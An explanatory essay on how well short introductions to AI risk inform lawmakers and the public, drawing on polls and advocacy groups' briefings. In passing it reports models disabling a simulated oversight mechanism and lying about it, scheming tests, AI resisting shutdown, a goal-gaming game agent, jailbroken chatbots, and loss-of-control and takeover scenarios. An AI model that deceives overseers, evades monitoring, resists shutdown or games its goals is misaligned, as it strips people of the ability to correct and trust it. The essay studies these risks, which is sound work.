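# Can short introductions to AI risk inform policymakers and the public?

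## What a short introduction to AI risk is and what gap it is meant to close

A short introduction to AI risk is a text, video, talk or briefing that takes an hour or less and explains to someone with no background how artificial intelligence might do serious harm and what people could do about it. Campaign groups, researchers and public bodies produce these introductions because the specialist literature is long and technical, and hardly anyone outside the field will read it. For example, ControlAI, a campaign group that wants strict legal limits on the most advanced AI, gives British parliamentarians a 45-minute briefing.

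Short introductions to AI risk have four intended audiences. Policymakers (legislators, ministers, civil servants and their staff) must write or vote on rules for a technology that few of them have studied. Funders, such as foundations and wealthy donors, choose which research and campaigns get money. Educators pass the material on to their students, including any mistakes in it. The general public votes, and politicians monitor its concerns. One piece can reach several of these groups. For example, leticiagarcia (2025) of ControlAI wrote *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* as advice for other campaigners, and a university writing teacher asked in the comments to assign it to first-year students in a course on persuasion.

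Much of this material is persuasion. Many of the groups that write introductions want readers to end up worried, and some of them also run the surveys that measure whether readers do, so it matters who ran each survey.

### The risks and the proposed remedies

Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, quote the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, who divide AI risks into malicious uses, an irreversible loss of human control, and large-scale social harms.

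Misuse is the simplest risk to explain. Someone wants to do harm, and an AI system makes it easier or quicker by doing what they ask. A fraudster clones a voice, a police state watches every street at once, or an attacker with little training gets help with a computer virus or a dangerous pathogen. Lay people take this kind of risk seriously. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of US adults, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own.

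An AI accident is a failure that nobody wanted, as when a hospital buys an undertested diagnostic system that misses tumours. Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. This could happen because of how modern AI is made. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but AI developers feed large volumes of data to a neural network, a program loosely inspired by the brain, which picks up patterns from the data. The result is a huge set of numbers that nobody can read as instructions, so developers cannot simply look inside to check what the system has learned to aim at. If it has learned a different aim from the one they intended, a capable system might work out that following their intentions is a poor way to achieve it. As leticiagarcia points out, it would not have to be conscious or evil to do so. The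 worry is greater for superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. In the worst case, advanced AI would cause the death of all humans, a possibility known as extinction risk. Specialists disagree widely about how likely that is.

AI can cause social and economic harm even when it works as designed. A firm replaces its clerks with software, and they lose their jobs. Cheap machine-made text and pictures crowd out reliable news. A hiring program learns from past decisions and repeats their prejudice. This category overlaps with others (surveillance could just as easily count as misuse), but its harms are the closest to daily life. The British government's department for science and technology showed 30,698 people a list of possible risks, and 74% selected inaccurate information, 69% privacy and security, and 63% the loss of jobs (DSIT, 2026).

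Testing comes before the other remedies. Testers put a system into a constructed situation and record what it does. ControlAI's briefers point lawmakers to a 2024 experiment by Apollo Research, a testing organisation, on whether leading models would scheme, meaning pursue an aim while hiding it from the people in charge. A test can find a problem but doesn't fix it, and a pass only shows how the system behaves in the situations the testers thought of.

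Company safety rules set out what a developer will do with such results. A company might promise to add safeguards or withhold a model if tests show it could help someone build a weapon. The company can adopt or drop such a rule within weeks, and outsiders usually cannot enforce it.

Regulation puts the duty into law. It can range from a duty to publish test results to a system of licences, and ControlAI's programme is near the strict end. According to leticiagarcia's summary, the group wants an independent regulator and a licence for training any model that takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. Large cloud computing providers would have to track their hardware and verify their customers' identities. The regulator could also ban some things, including the development of superintelligence.

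A halt means developers stop building more powerful systems, either for a fixed time or until someone can show that the next ones are safe. A sizable minority of US adults support some form of halt. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll that offered four options, 30% chose stopping the development of powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing it down.

### Awareness, understanding, concern and policy support

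People who say that an introduction "worked" may be referring to awareness, understanding, concern or policy support. Awareness is having heard that a risk is claimed to exist. Understanding is being able to restate why the risk might arise, what is disputed and what could be done. Concern is how likely or serious a person judges the risk to be. Policy support is saying that a government should act, or signing or voting for it to do so.

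An imaginary town councillor, Marian, hears on the radio in January that some scientists think AI could wipe out humanity. She is now aware of the claim but couldn't explain why they believe it. In March she reads a twenty-page booklet and can then explain the argument: how engineers train these systems, why nobody can check what a system is aiming at, what the doubters reply, and which laws people have proposed. She understands the argument but thinks it is wrong, so she isn't worried. Over the summer, a run of news stories about misbehaving AI agents changes her mind, and she becomes concerned. A campaigner then asks her to sign a petition for licensing, but she refuses because she expects a licensing office to protect the big companies and stop nothing.

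Nor does anyone have to take the steps in order. Had the campaigner knocked in December, Marian might have signed out of politeness.

Polling shows a gap near the end of this sequence. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered US voters from May and June 2026. 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6% put AI among their top two issues. Exactly a quarter of the sample thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. The title's "don't care" goes too far, since a voter can rank two other problems higher and still want a law on AI. But the figures do show that a stated belief in catastrophe is a poor guide to a person's political priorities.

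Much of the case for short introductions rests on the information deficit model, which assumes that people hold unscientific views mainly because they lack information, and that supplying it changes their views. Applied to AI, the model implies that readers who learn how the technology could go wrong will become more concerned and then support measures to reduce the risk. The model has many critics, but polls can partly check its starting claim that people lack the information.

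### How much people already know

Almost all Americans have heard of AI. *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults by Pew Research Center, which takes no policy positions. Some 48% had heard or read a lot about AI, and another 48% a little. In 2022 the shares were 26% and 59%, though Pew cut a short preamble from the question in 2026, which may have affected the latest answers. When Pew asked which technology first came to mind, chatbots were the most common answer at 29%, while 8% mentioned robots or science fiction. People therefore most often associate AI with tools that answer questions and draft emails, which are quite different from the systems that worry the writers of short introductions to AI risk.

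Fewer people think they know much about AI. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) from March, 14% of US adults felt they knew a great deal about AI, 31% a good amount, 34% just some and 19% hardly anything. The sample was 1,397 adults, with a margin of error of 3.3 points, according to Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026). The answers in April 2025 were nearly the same (12, 35, 34 and 17%), and sampling error alone could explain the differences. Yet over those eleven months, the share of Americans who used AI to research topics rose from 37% to 51%. Many people therefore started using the tools without feeling better informed, so there is little reason to expect everyday use alone to close the gap.

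In September, the same pollsters found that 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, and 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In March, 53% had said they knew just some or hardly anything about AI. Unless people came to feel much better informed over the summer, many are worried about AI and support safety standards even though, by their own account, they know little about it.

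In Britain, the gap depends heavily on age. DSIT surveyed adults between November 2025 and March 2026 and found that 97% were at least aware of AI. Among those aged 16 to 19, 84% said they knew "a lot" or "a fair amount" about it, compared with 48% at ages 55 to 64, 19% at 75 to 84, and 9% at 85 or over. These figures call for some caution because only about one in five adults in the sampled households responded, but that is unlikely to explain such large differences between age groups. The differences matter for introductions because legislators and foundation trustees are rarely in the youngest group.

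Older British surveys give a rough idea of how well people think they understand AI. In CDEI's *Public Attitudes to Data and AI* (2023), a government tracker survey, 12% said they could explain in detail what AI is and 54% said they could explain it partially. In RTA's *Public Attitudes to Data and AI, Wave 4* (2024), only a quarter said they had a good understanding. Both surveys predate the latest wave of AI products, and both rely on self-ratings, which are a weak measure here because someone who has just found out how much there is to know may well rate their own understanding lower.

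These knowledge questions are all about AI in general. Someone could explain fairly well how a chatbot produces sentences without ever having come across the idea of loss of control. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tracks public awareness of extinction risk from AI and wants that awareness to grow, asks about that risk more directly. Its survey has an open question asking people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a hundred years, and it counts anyone who lists AI, robots or computers as aware. In 2026, 34% of respondents met that standard, up from 7% in December 2022.

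The 34% comes from a sample of 300 US adults on Prolific, a website that recruits survey participants, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about five points either way. The group does not think the figure is very meaningful on its own, and says that some participants clearly did not take the questions seriously. The question also mixes awareness with concern. Marian in March knew the argument but rejected it, so she would have left AI off her list and been counted as unaware. The method therefore probably understates how many people have heard the claim.

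A reader commenting on Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the write-up of the December 2025 survey wave, argued that raising awareness was nearly done because a quarter of the public now named AI unprompted. That seems roughly right for awareness in the narrow sense, but it doesn't show that people understand the risk, since someone can list AI as one of three dangers without knowing how the danger would arise.

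The best data on elected officials are several years old. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed random samples of county, municipal and township officials, 524 in 2022 and 504 in 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT's release. Across both waves, just over half felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI in their position (the paper gives 52% in its summary and 54% in its results), and 30% felt adequately informed. Even so, 83% expected AI to increase surveillance, 69% expected more misinformation, and support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% between the waves. On international conflicts, 26% answered "don't know". A majority also thought it unlikely that their local government would have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, which gave them little reason to learn about it. We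 don't know how well these findings apply to state or national politicians in 2026.

ControlAI's figures are more recent but much less rigorous. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, leticiagarcia briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians, roughly a third from the House of Commons, a third from the Lords and a third from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. By this account, 80 to 85% were "only somewhat familiar with AI", and most had only used a chatbot occasionally, for example for help with a speech. This estimate is the briefer's impression from conversations, not the result of a questionnaire, and it comes from an organisation whose work presupposes that lawmakers need briefing. The parliamentarians who accepted a meeting may also differ from those who ignored the invitation, though it is hard to say in which direction.

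The account of staffing is easier to believe because it depends less on judgement. A member of the Commons typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems. Members of the devolved legislatures have two to four, and some members of the Lords have none. Hardly any office can spare someone to study AI. Most staff who met the briefers knew little about it, though many said they wanted to learn more. One staff member thought ChatGPT was useful for finding chicken recipes, though not very good ones. One parliamentarian, on hearing about the risks, replied that a company's board would stop it from building anything unacceptably dangerous. Others assumed that engineers had programmed everything an AI system does.

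## How the materials are written and used

Staff in an office of three or four people are unlikely to read a 220-page report on AI risk, but they may read something much shorter. Introductions to the subject range from a single sentence to about an hour of reading.

### From one sentence to an hour

The best-known short text on AI risk is 22 words long. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published it on 30 May 2023 to argue that lowering the chance of AI causing human extinction should be "a global priority" alongside other society-wide dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* lists signatories including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, the top prize in computing.

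The organisers kept the statement short on purpose. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble in which they explained that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a succinct text might open up discussion. *Statement on AI Extinction*, their announcement on a discussion forum, adds that they hoped to bring the subject further into the Overton window, the range of opinions that people can voice without seeming odd. Brevity also made the statement easier to sign, because signatories didn't have to agree on how extinction would come about, how likely it was or what governments should do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, signed it after declining to sign an open letter earlier that year that called for a pause in AI development. A blog post titled *Statement on AI Risk*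 (2023) notes his signature with approval.

For the same reason, a newcomer learns very little from it. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", according to Vincent, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*. But his account of how AI might cause a catastrophe went to journalists by email. Bova (2023), in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity*, reported part of it, including AI-designed bioweapons. The press release also overstates its case by describing the coalition of signatories as "establishing" extinction risk as one of the world's most important problems. The signatures usefully show that eminent people take the risk seriously, but they can't show that those people are right. Later introductions still rely on them. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a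 non-profit that expects catastrophe if smarter-than-human AI arrives this decade, quotes the statement near the top and mentions its wide endorsement by senior researchers.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments requested at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, reviews the research on general-purpose AI with guidance from more than 100 experts and makes no policy recommendations. The full report has 220 pages and 1,451 references, but policymakers can read its three-page executive summary, which has roughly 1,300 words and would take most people six minutes. The summary covers what AI can do, eight kinds of risk and the main ways of managing them. It has three sentences on loss of control, compared with about eight pages in the body of the report.

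Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources shortened the report further. Its page *International AI safety report 2026*, last updated in June 2026, reduces the risks to three bullet points with one example each: cyberattacks, misleading information and risks to the labour market. The page leaves out loss of control, which the report discusses.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* is a briefing booklet for American policymakers by Andrew Reddie, Oliver Stephenson and Yong-Bee Lim. It accompanies a longer report, planned for 15 May 2026, that the Federation produced with the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The booklet has eight pages, including the cover and endnotes, and its roughly 2,000 words take less than ten minutes to read. Given that partnership, it is surprisingly even-handed. It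 sorts opinion into three camps: people who think AI is mostly hype, people who expect superintelligence, and people who see AI as a powerful but "normal" technology that institutions will absorb over decades.

They then borrow a rule of thumb from national security, in which risk depends on threat (who might act, and why), vulnerability (where systems can fail) and consequence (what happens when they do). In their example, a cyberattack, AI raises the threat by cutting the time, cost and skill an attacker needs. The targets are vulnerable because they depend on complex digital systems and on staff who can fall for a targeted fake message. The consequences can extend beyond the original target because even a limited breach can spread from one piece of infrastructure to another. Someone who sees AI as hype would call all this overrated, someone who sees it as "normal technology" would expect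 defences to spread over a couple of decades, and someone worried about superintelligence would want drastic regulation soon.

AISafety.info's *A case for AI safety* (April 2025 version) is written for the general public. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI risk, started the website as a collection of questions and answers. It had 280 answers when the site published *Stampy’s AI Safety Info soft launch*. In *Community Feedback Request*, the team put the article's reading time at 16 minutes and said they wanted it to be the one article for people who only have time to read one. Its style is closer to a magazine feature than a briefing. For example, it compares society to a frog in slowly heating water and says human-level AI might arrive before the reader's passport expires.

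The same team wrote a longer version, made up of 14 articles that take three to five minutes each, or 42 to 70 minutes in all. Even this is too short for more than a rough overview, according to AISafety.info's *Intro to AI safety*. *Deadly by Default*, an 8,000-word primer, is between the two in length. A MIRI employee wrote it in a personal capacity for readers at the level of a smart high-school student, and estimates that it takes 25 to 45 minutes to read.

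AISafety.info describes its purpose in two different ways. On the page *What is this site about?*, it promises to inform people about extinction risk without advocating any particular policy, and to represent all the major positions where researchers disagree. In the feedback request, the team called the introductions "a frank presentation of our beliefs". A website with hundreds of articles has room to do both, but people who read only the 16-minute version mostly get the team's own beliefs.

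### How each audience gets them

Policymakers often hear about AI risk in a meeting, such as ControlAI's 45-minute briefing, and a booklet can help them prepare. The Federation of American Scientists' booklet is unusual because it also helps officials question whoever is briefing them. It has five questions for anyone who proposes a policy:

- Who or what is the relevant actor: people, people working with AI, or AI systems by themselves?
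- What is the evidence?
- Is the main worry an accident, deliberate misuse or loss of control?
- What evidence would change your mind?
- Will that evidence arrive before it is too late to act?

An official could put these to a campaigner or a company lobbyist, or indeed to the booklet's own authors.

Campaigners have also paid for persuasive material. The *AI Safety Arguments Competition* offered $20,000 in prizes for short arguments to use with policymakers, managers at technology companies and machine-learning researchers. Its organisers wrote that it was essential to convince such people "sooner rather than later".

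There is little public record of how funders use short introductions. *The case for superintelligence safety as a cause* is the nearest thing to an overview for them. It is a non-technical essay from the forum of effective altruism, a movement whose members compare causes before they give money or choose a career. The essay argues that if a superintelligent machine would do better at its goal by staying switched on, or by preventing anyone from changing the goal, it has a reason to resist its owners. It then says that the field working on this problem is short of funding, time and talent. In January 2025 AISafety.info asked members of the same movement who favoured other causes to test the script of a 12-minute video, because such people had complained that most material on AI safety was too technical or too specific. Both examples concern individuals who might give, and neither shows whether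 a foundation has ever made a grant because of a short introduction. Large funders may well rely on their own staff and on private conversations.

Educators' use of these introductions is nearly as poorly documented. A student or teacher who visits Durham AI Safety's *AI Safety and Why It Matters* will find the opening of the summary from AISafety.info's longer introduction, almost word for word. The Durham site was still under construction. BlueDot, which teaches people about AI safety, runs a short course on the future of AI, and a commenter on the feedback request recommended it as a model of page layout. A writing teacher wanted to assign ControlAI's post to first-year students, but was teaching persuasion. None of these cases includes a lesson plan or any record of what students learned.

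Introductions for the public spread mainly through links. The AISafety.info team expected its articles to get between a few thousand and tens of thousands of views, helped by a video from Miles that would link to them. The team also hoped that supporters would text the link to friends, because some had said that explaining the risk in person was difficult, tiresome and easy to get wrong. ControlAI's *What is AI Extinction Risk?*, another web page for the public, moves quickly from describing the danger to calling, as a first step, for a ban on developing superintelligence.

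### The argument for loss of control, step by step

The argument for loss of control has about six steps. *A case for AI safety* goes through all of them, so it is a good text to follow.

The first two steps are that developers train AI instead of writing it line by line, and that nobody understands the result very well. Developers can therefore only adjust a system until its behaviour looks right and hope it also behaves well in situations the training examples did not cover.

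Companies are also building systems that act on their own, because they expect such systems to be useful and profitable. AISafety.info uses the word "goal" in a modest sense, to mean an outcome that a system consistently pushes towards in different situations. A chess program has the goal of winning, but it can only make legal moves. A system that can send emails, spend money and run other software has many more ways to pursue its goal.

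The goal that a system learns may differ from the one its developers intended. In the article's main example, researchers trained a program to get a high score in a boat-racing game, and it learned to go round in circles collecting power-ups instead of finishing the race. The researchers had picked the wrong target. Bengio and colleagues describe a different failure, in which researchers trained a program to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the program still went to the old spot. The target was right, but the program had learned to go to a place instead of to the coin. Choosing targets more carefully would prevent the first failure but not the second, and the 16-minute article covers only the first. Its other example, in which users tricked ChatGPT into breaking its rules, illustrates the problem less well because the unwanted aims were the users'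 own.

More capable systems may be harder to correct. AISafety.info illustrates this with a superintelligent machine whose only goal is that its owner never runs out of coffee. The machine secures a supply, then land to grow the beans, and then stops people from switching it off, because it can't deliver coffee when it is off. The team admits that the example is contrived, but claims that almost any goal gives a sufficiently capable system a reason to gather resources and avoid interference. Some laboratory evidence supports part of this claim. Bengio and colleagues report that models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. This is evidence that models can do such things under an extreme instruction, but weaker evidence that they would do so without one. Some critics doubt the argument because they think AI will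 never become capable enough, and others because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time.

The last step leads from loss of control to catastrophe. A system that nobody can stop might remove people because they are in its way, as farmers remove pests, or use up what people need to live. AISafety.info calls extinction the most likely result of deploying a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with human intentions) and compares humanity to a novice playing a chess grandmaster. The comparison is incomplete because chess players start with equal pieces, while an AI system starts with whatever access people have given it.

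The four main texts cover these steps very unevenly. In the table, "explanation" means the text gives newcomers a reason, "authority" means it supports the claim only with signatures, a citation or the writers' standing, and "absent" means it omits the point.

| Step or topic | One-sentence statement | Executive summary | Briefing booklet | 16-minute introduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers train AI instead of writing it line by line | Absent | Absent | Absent | Explanation |
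| Nobody understands its workings well | Absent | Authority | Authority | Explanation |
| Companies build it to act on its own | Absent | Brief explanation | Authority | Explanation |
| Its aims may differ from the intended ones | Absent | Absent | Absent | Explanation |
| More capable systems are harder to correct | Absent | Partial explanation | Authority | Explanation |
| Loss of control could end in global catastrophe | Authority | Absent | Authority | Explanation |
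| What people could do about it | Absent | Explanation | Explanation | Brief mention of a slowdown or halt |
| How likely it is | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Where experts disagree | Absent | Absent for loss of control | Explanation | Two sentences |

Both policy texts omit the idea that an AI system might end up with the wrong aims. A legislator who read them would know about testing and layered safeguards but would struggle to say why an AI system might act against its makers. The booklet's main passage on the subject is two sentences long. It says that very capable AI "may not be controllable" and cites a bare web link in an endnote. Elsewhere the booklet mentions that people in a hurry may lose effective control as AI becomes part of their decision-making. This is a real concern, but Bengio and colleagues treat it as a separate problem, and a reader could easily mistake it for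 all that loss of control means.

*A case for AI safety* has the opposite weakness. It explains the danger at length, then says that no widely accepted plan exists and that a growing group of people see slowing or stopping development as a necessary first step. Its two sentences on dissent mention people who think human-level AI is decades away and people who think it can be controlled like any other technology, but don't properly answer either group. The next paragraph refers to a "growing consensus among experts". A commenter on the feedback request pointed out that an article that answers every objection is too long to finish, while one that skips a reader's favourite objection won't persuade that reader. The commenter suggested collapsible sections, and the team agreed that the balance was hard to strike.

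None of the four texts would be enough on its own for a newcomer to understand the risk, the dispute and the remedies. The booklet and the 16-minute article together come fairly close, and reading both takes less than half an hour.

None of the four introductions gives a probability of losing control of AI. This may be honest, since Bengio and colleagues also give no figure in their section on loss of control and write that expert opinion "varies greatly". But the executive summary omits that phrase, so people who read only the summary can't tell whether the number is missing because experts disagree or because nobody tried to estimate it.

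### What shortening costs

Qualifications are the easiest thing to cut when shortening a report. On jobs, the executive summary of the *International AI Safety Report* states that early evidence "shows no effect on overall employment". The body of the report supports this with two national studies, one from Denmark and one from the United States, and calls the early evidence mixed. The summary isn't wrong, but it makes the evidence sound more settled than it is.

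The cuts to the section on loss of control matter more. Bengio and colleagues argue there that loss of control would require a system able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the chance. The setting depends on what the system can reach, what it has permission to do, and whether it works with anything critical, such as a power grid. A customer-service chatbot has far fewer opportunities to cause trouble than a system that can rent its own computers. Legislators can change the setting directly by restricting what AI systems may access in sensitive places. The executive summary mentions only ability, and the Australian page mentions none of the three. AISafety.info mentions that systems are getting more access to the world but doesn't present this as a choice that people could make differently.

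Numbers tend to lose their context. The report's labour chapter opens with a box of key points, including that around 60% of jobs in advanced economies are exposed to general-purpose AI. A page later, the report explains that this is one study's estimate and that "exposed" covers both jobs that AI could complement and jobs whose tasks it could perform. A speaker who quoted only the box could easily leave the audience thinking that 60% of jobs are about to disappear. Forecasts have a similar problem. The AISafety.info article emphasises that the leaders of AI companies believe they could build human-level AI within a decade. They know the technology well, but they also have an incentive to impress investors, and the article gives no range of forecasts from anyone else.

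Examples go out of date within months. Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. They also reported that the length of the tasks agents can handle had doubled every seven months on average since 2019. On that trend, agents would have been able to complete hour-long tasks by the summer. The executive summary's statement that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control can also go out of date, because it describes the systems of late 2025. The introduction to the full report says that the evidence dates from before December 2025, but the executive summary doesn't.

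A website is easier to update than a printed booklet, but only people who visit the original see the updates. In one article from the longer series, AISafety.info said the largest training runs cost around $100 million and that spending was growing by a factor of 2.6 a year. At that rate, the largest runs would cost about $260 million one year later. The team also posted the article on a discussion forum, with a note at the top saying that the most up-to-date version was on its own website.

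## The case that plain explanation is what is missing

Many people who make decisions about AI have never heard the argument for extinction risk, and some campaigners think this is the main obstacle to action. *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, by the originator of ControlAI's strategy, argues that most lay people and policymakers have not heard of superintelligence, extinction risk or what it would take to prevent them. On this view, other policy groups worry too much about seeming respectable because they assume that lawmakers already know the case and need persuading. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* therefore has only two steps: design policies, then inform every relevant person in the democratic process.

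Leticia García Martínez leads ControlAI's work with British parliamentarians, and wrote the 2025 post on briefing 70 of them under the name leticiagarcia. Mass_Driver is the username of an advocate at the Center for AI Policy, a small Washington group, whose essay series *An Activist View of AI Governance* includes *We're Not Advertising Enough* (2025). Noah Wilson wants a mass public movement. Between them they rely on five premises:

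1. Decision-makers do not know the basic facts about AI risk.
2. They have no time to learn them from technical papers.
3. The core argument can be short without becoming false.
4. People who grasp the argument want action.
5. Each person who speaks publicly makes it easier for the next.

If all five hold, explaining the risk to more people is a cheap way to get action, and some research funding should go to explanation instead.

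### What decision-makers know and have time to read

In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez quotes Mass_Driver describing experiences in Washington. In December 2024, staff in at least five congressional offices were very surprised that whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. Two months later, a member of the House of Representatives didn't know that people can't simply read what goes on inside a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In April 2025, the director of a district office asked for material to help explain what a data centre is. These are anecdotes from someone whose job was to fill such gaps in knowledge, but they fit ControlAI's impression that most British parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI.

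*The current bottleneck is political will not research*, an essay by the head of CeSIA, a think tank that briefs European and international officials, reports a search of 1,534 submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance. About 7% raised concerns about loss of control, and fewer than 1% described a threat to human existence. However, the organisations that wrote the submissions may have left out risks they knew about. The essay also describes a joint text in which around ten civil society groups named no specific risk because they feared that officials would stop reading. Most of these groups had publicly called for "red lines" on AI.

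A stronger objection is that policymakers have heard the argument and rejected it. The policy analyst Dean Ball made this point after an AI summit in Delhi, saying that people in global policy circles consider talk of very powerful AI impolite and hear it as an American imperialist idea. CeSIA's head replies that Ball himself changed some minds in Delhi with a report in hand, and that distrust of American companies is a reason to send advocates who are independent of them. That seems right, but it implies that who gives the explanation can matter as much as its content.

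The claim about time is less controversial. British parliamentarians have small teams, and García Martínez writes that they can't search the web for technical papers and work out what the terms mean. The main dispute is over how many people should write papers and how many should explain them. Mass_Driver counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates in US AI governance, or about 3.6 researchers per advocate. Mass_Driver thinks advocacy should be the central activity, because AI companies have bad incentives and changing them takes political pressure. A study can't add to that pressure until someone takes it to a lawmaker, and there are few people to do so.

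Researchers can reply that a briefing without research behind it is just an assertion. CeSIA's head uses the same laboratory study of misbehaving AI models in every presentation to policymakers, and García Martínez calls research a necessary first step. She agrees that advocacy urgently needs more resources but puts little weight on the exact ratio. Both she and Mass_Driver have an interest in the answer, and Mass_Driver's series opens by asking for donations to the Center for AI Policy. The count shows that advocates are scarce but not how many would be enough.

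### Inferential distance

Inferential distance is the number of steps between what a listener already accepts and the conclusion. leticiagarcia takes the idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that people who fail to explain something have usually gone back one step when they needed to go back two or more.

Suppose a briefer tells a member of parliament that some AI systems have resisted being shut down. The member believes that software only does what an engineer has told it to do, and so concludes that an engineer wrote a program to resist shutdown. The obvious remedy is to find the engineer and delete the code. García Martínez reports that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that nobody had programmed this kind of behaviour. To get from the member's belief to the briefer's worry takes about three steps:

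- Developers train the system instead of programming its behaviour, and nobody can read the result well.
- The system can therefore pick up behaviour that nobody chose, and there is no faulty line to delete.
- Developers don't know how to prevent this reliably, and the same failure in a more capable system could do far more damage.

A briefer who starts at the last step will sound alarmist or confused. ControlAI's briefers cover the first step with the phrase "grown, not built", from *The Compendium* (2024) by Connor Leahy, Gabriel Alfour and others. As leticiagarcia points out, the phrase also has to be useful after the meeting, because politicians who support a campaign must explain why in their own words. A commenter on the 2025 post reported stricter advice from civil servants, which was to explain things as if to a 12-year-old and make one point, or two at most.

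An explanation this short could easily mislead. "Grown, not built" accurately describes where the behaviour comes from, but engineers still choose the data, the targets and the tests. Researchers chose the score that the boat in the racing game was trained to maximise, even though nobody programmed the boat to go round in circles. A lawmaker might wrongly conclude that nobody was responsible, but a careful briefer can prevent that with one more sentence.

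The statement that ControlAI asks parliamentarians to support is harder to defend. It begins by accurately summarising the 22-word statement on extinction risk and who signed it. It then presents as certain a prediction that experts dispute, that "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security". García Martínez herself advises briefers to be open about how certain they are. Changing "would" to "could" would add no words, so brevity doesn't explain the choice.

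ControlAI also uses an argument that starts much closer to what listeners already believe, partly based on *A Narrow Path* (2024) by its own Andrea Miotti and co-authors. The argument is that high-risk industries have to meet strict safety standards, AI is comparable to them, and so AI should have to meet strict standards too. Most listeners already accept that a company must show that a bridge, a drug or an aircraft is safe before the public uses it. The weak point, as leticiagarcia acknowledges, is whether AI is similar enough. Engineers can calculate the load on a bridge, but there is no equivalent figure for a general-purpose AI system. A sceptic could conclude from this that the standards are unworkable, and a campaigner that the technology is more worrying.

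### From understanding to wanting action

Wilson came to the subject through conversations with friends and family. Some of them said that people always fear new technology and that the predicted disasters never come. Wilson answered that no law of nature says humans always pull through. Others said that a machine has no desires and so has no reason to turn malicious, and Wilson pointed out that a machine can't finish its task once it is switched off. These answers often seemed to persuade people, and Wilson concluded that scepticism comes from not understanding the risks rather than from disagreeing about them. A pilot with 100 readers also supported this conclusion, but it had no comparison group. Friends are also a poor test because, as Wilson's acknowledgements allow, they may have listened only out of politeness.

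Ball is a good counterexample. He takes superintelligence fairly seriously but prefers light regulation, because he fears that early laws will lock in the wrong approach and has little faith in the US government's competence. CeSIA's head replies in *The current bottleneck is political will not research* that the disagreement is about probability, and that if the chance of an AI takeover is about 50%, doing nothing is far more dangerous than passing a flawed law. But this reply shows that people have to accept a high probability as well as understand the argument, and the main short introductions don't give one. The step from understanding to wanting action is therefore the weakest part of the case.

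People may also want the wrong action. Richard Ngo, another writer on AI safety, argues that raising awareness can backfire when campaigners have no concrete proposals, because some listeners respond by starting AI companies, such as OpenAI. CeSIA's head accepts part of this but says campaigners now have clear requests, such as support for enforcing the European Union's rules. García Martínez learned a similar lesson when a parliamentarian interrupted her to say, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." She now brings up possible next steps earlier in the meeting.

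Even people who see explanation as the bottleneck disagree about how much one conversation can do. *The current bottleneck is political will not research* cites a study by Broockman and Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations moved attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, roughly from "somewhat opposed" to "slightly less opposed". CeSIA's head expects almost nothing from a single half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff, and wants officials to hear the same message many times from independent people. If that is right, even a clear booklet or briefing won't be enough on its own.

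### Why a public signature matters more than private agreement

Something is common knowledge when people know it, know that others know it, and know that the others know this too. Suppose eight councillors are all privately worried about AI, but nobody raises it because each thinks the others would laugh. Another leaflet would only repeat what they already believe. But if one of them signs a public statement, the others learn that at least one colleague is worried and willing to say so. Once three or four have signed, joining them would feel more normal than laughing at them.

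This is why ControlAI asks for a public signature at the end of a briefing. García Martínez describes a public stance as a verifiable signal that a lawmaker understands the issue, cares about it and wants others to know. Staff and MPs told her early on that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". The first supporter was the hardest to get, and the number then grew steadily from about 10 to between 40 and 50. After that, supporters began introducing colleagues, and each new signature took less effort. By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed.

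The pattern fits the theory, but alarming news could also explain it. García Martínez says that sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development increased lawmakers' interest over the same period, and more constituents were writing to their MPs. Nobody can tell how much each cause contributed just by counting signatures.

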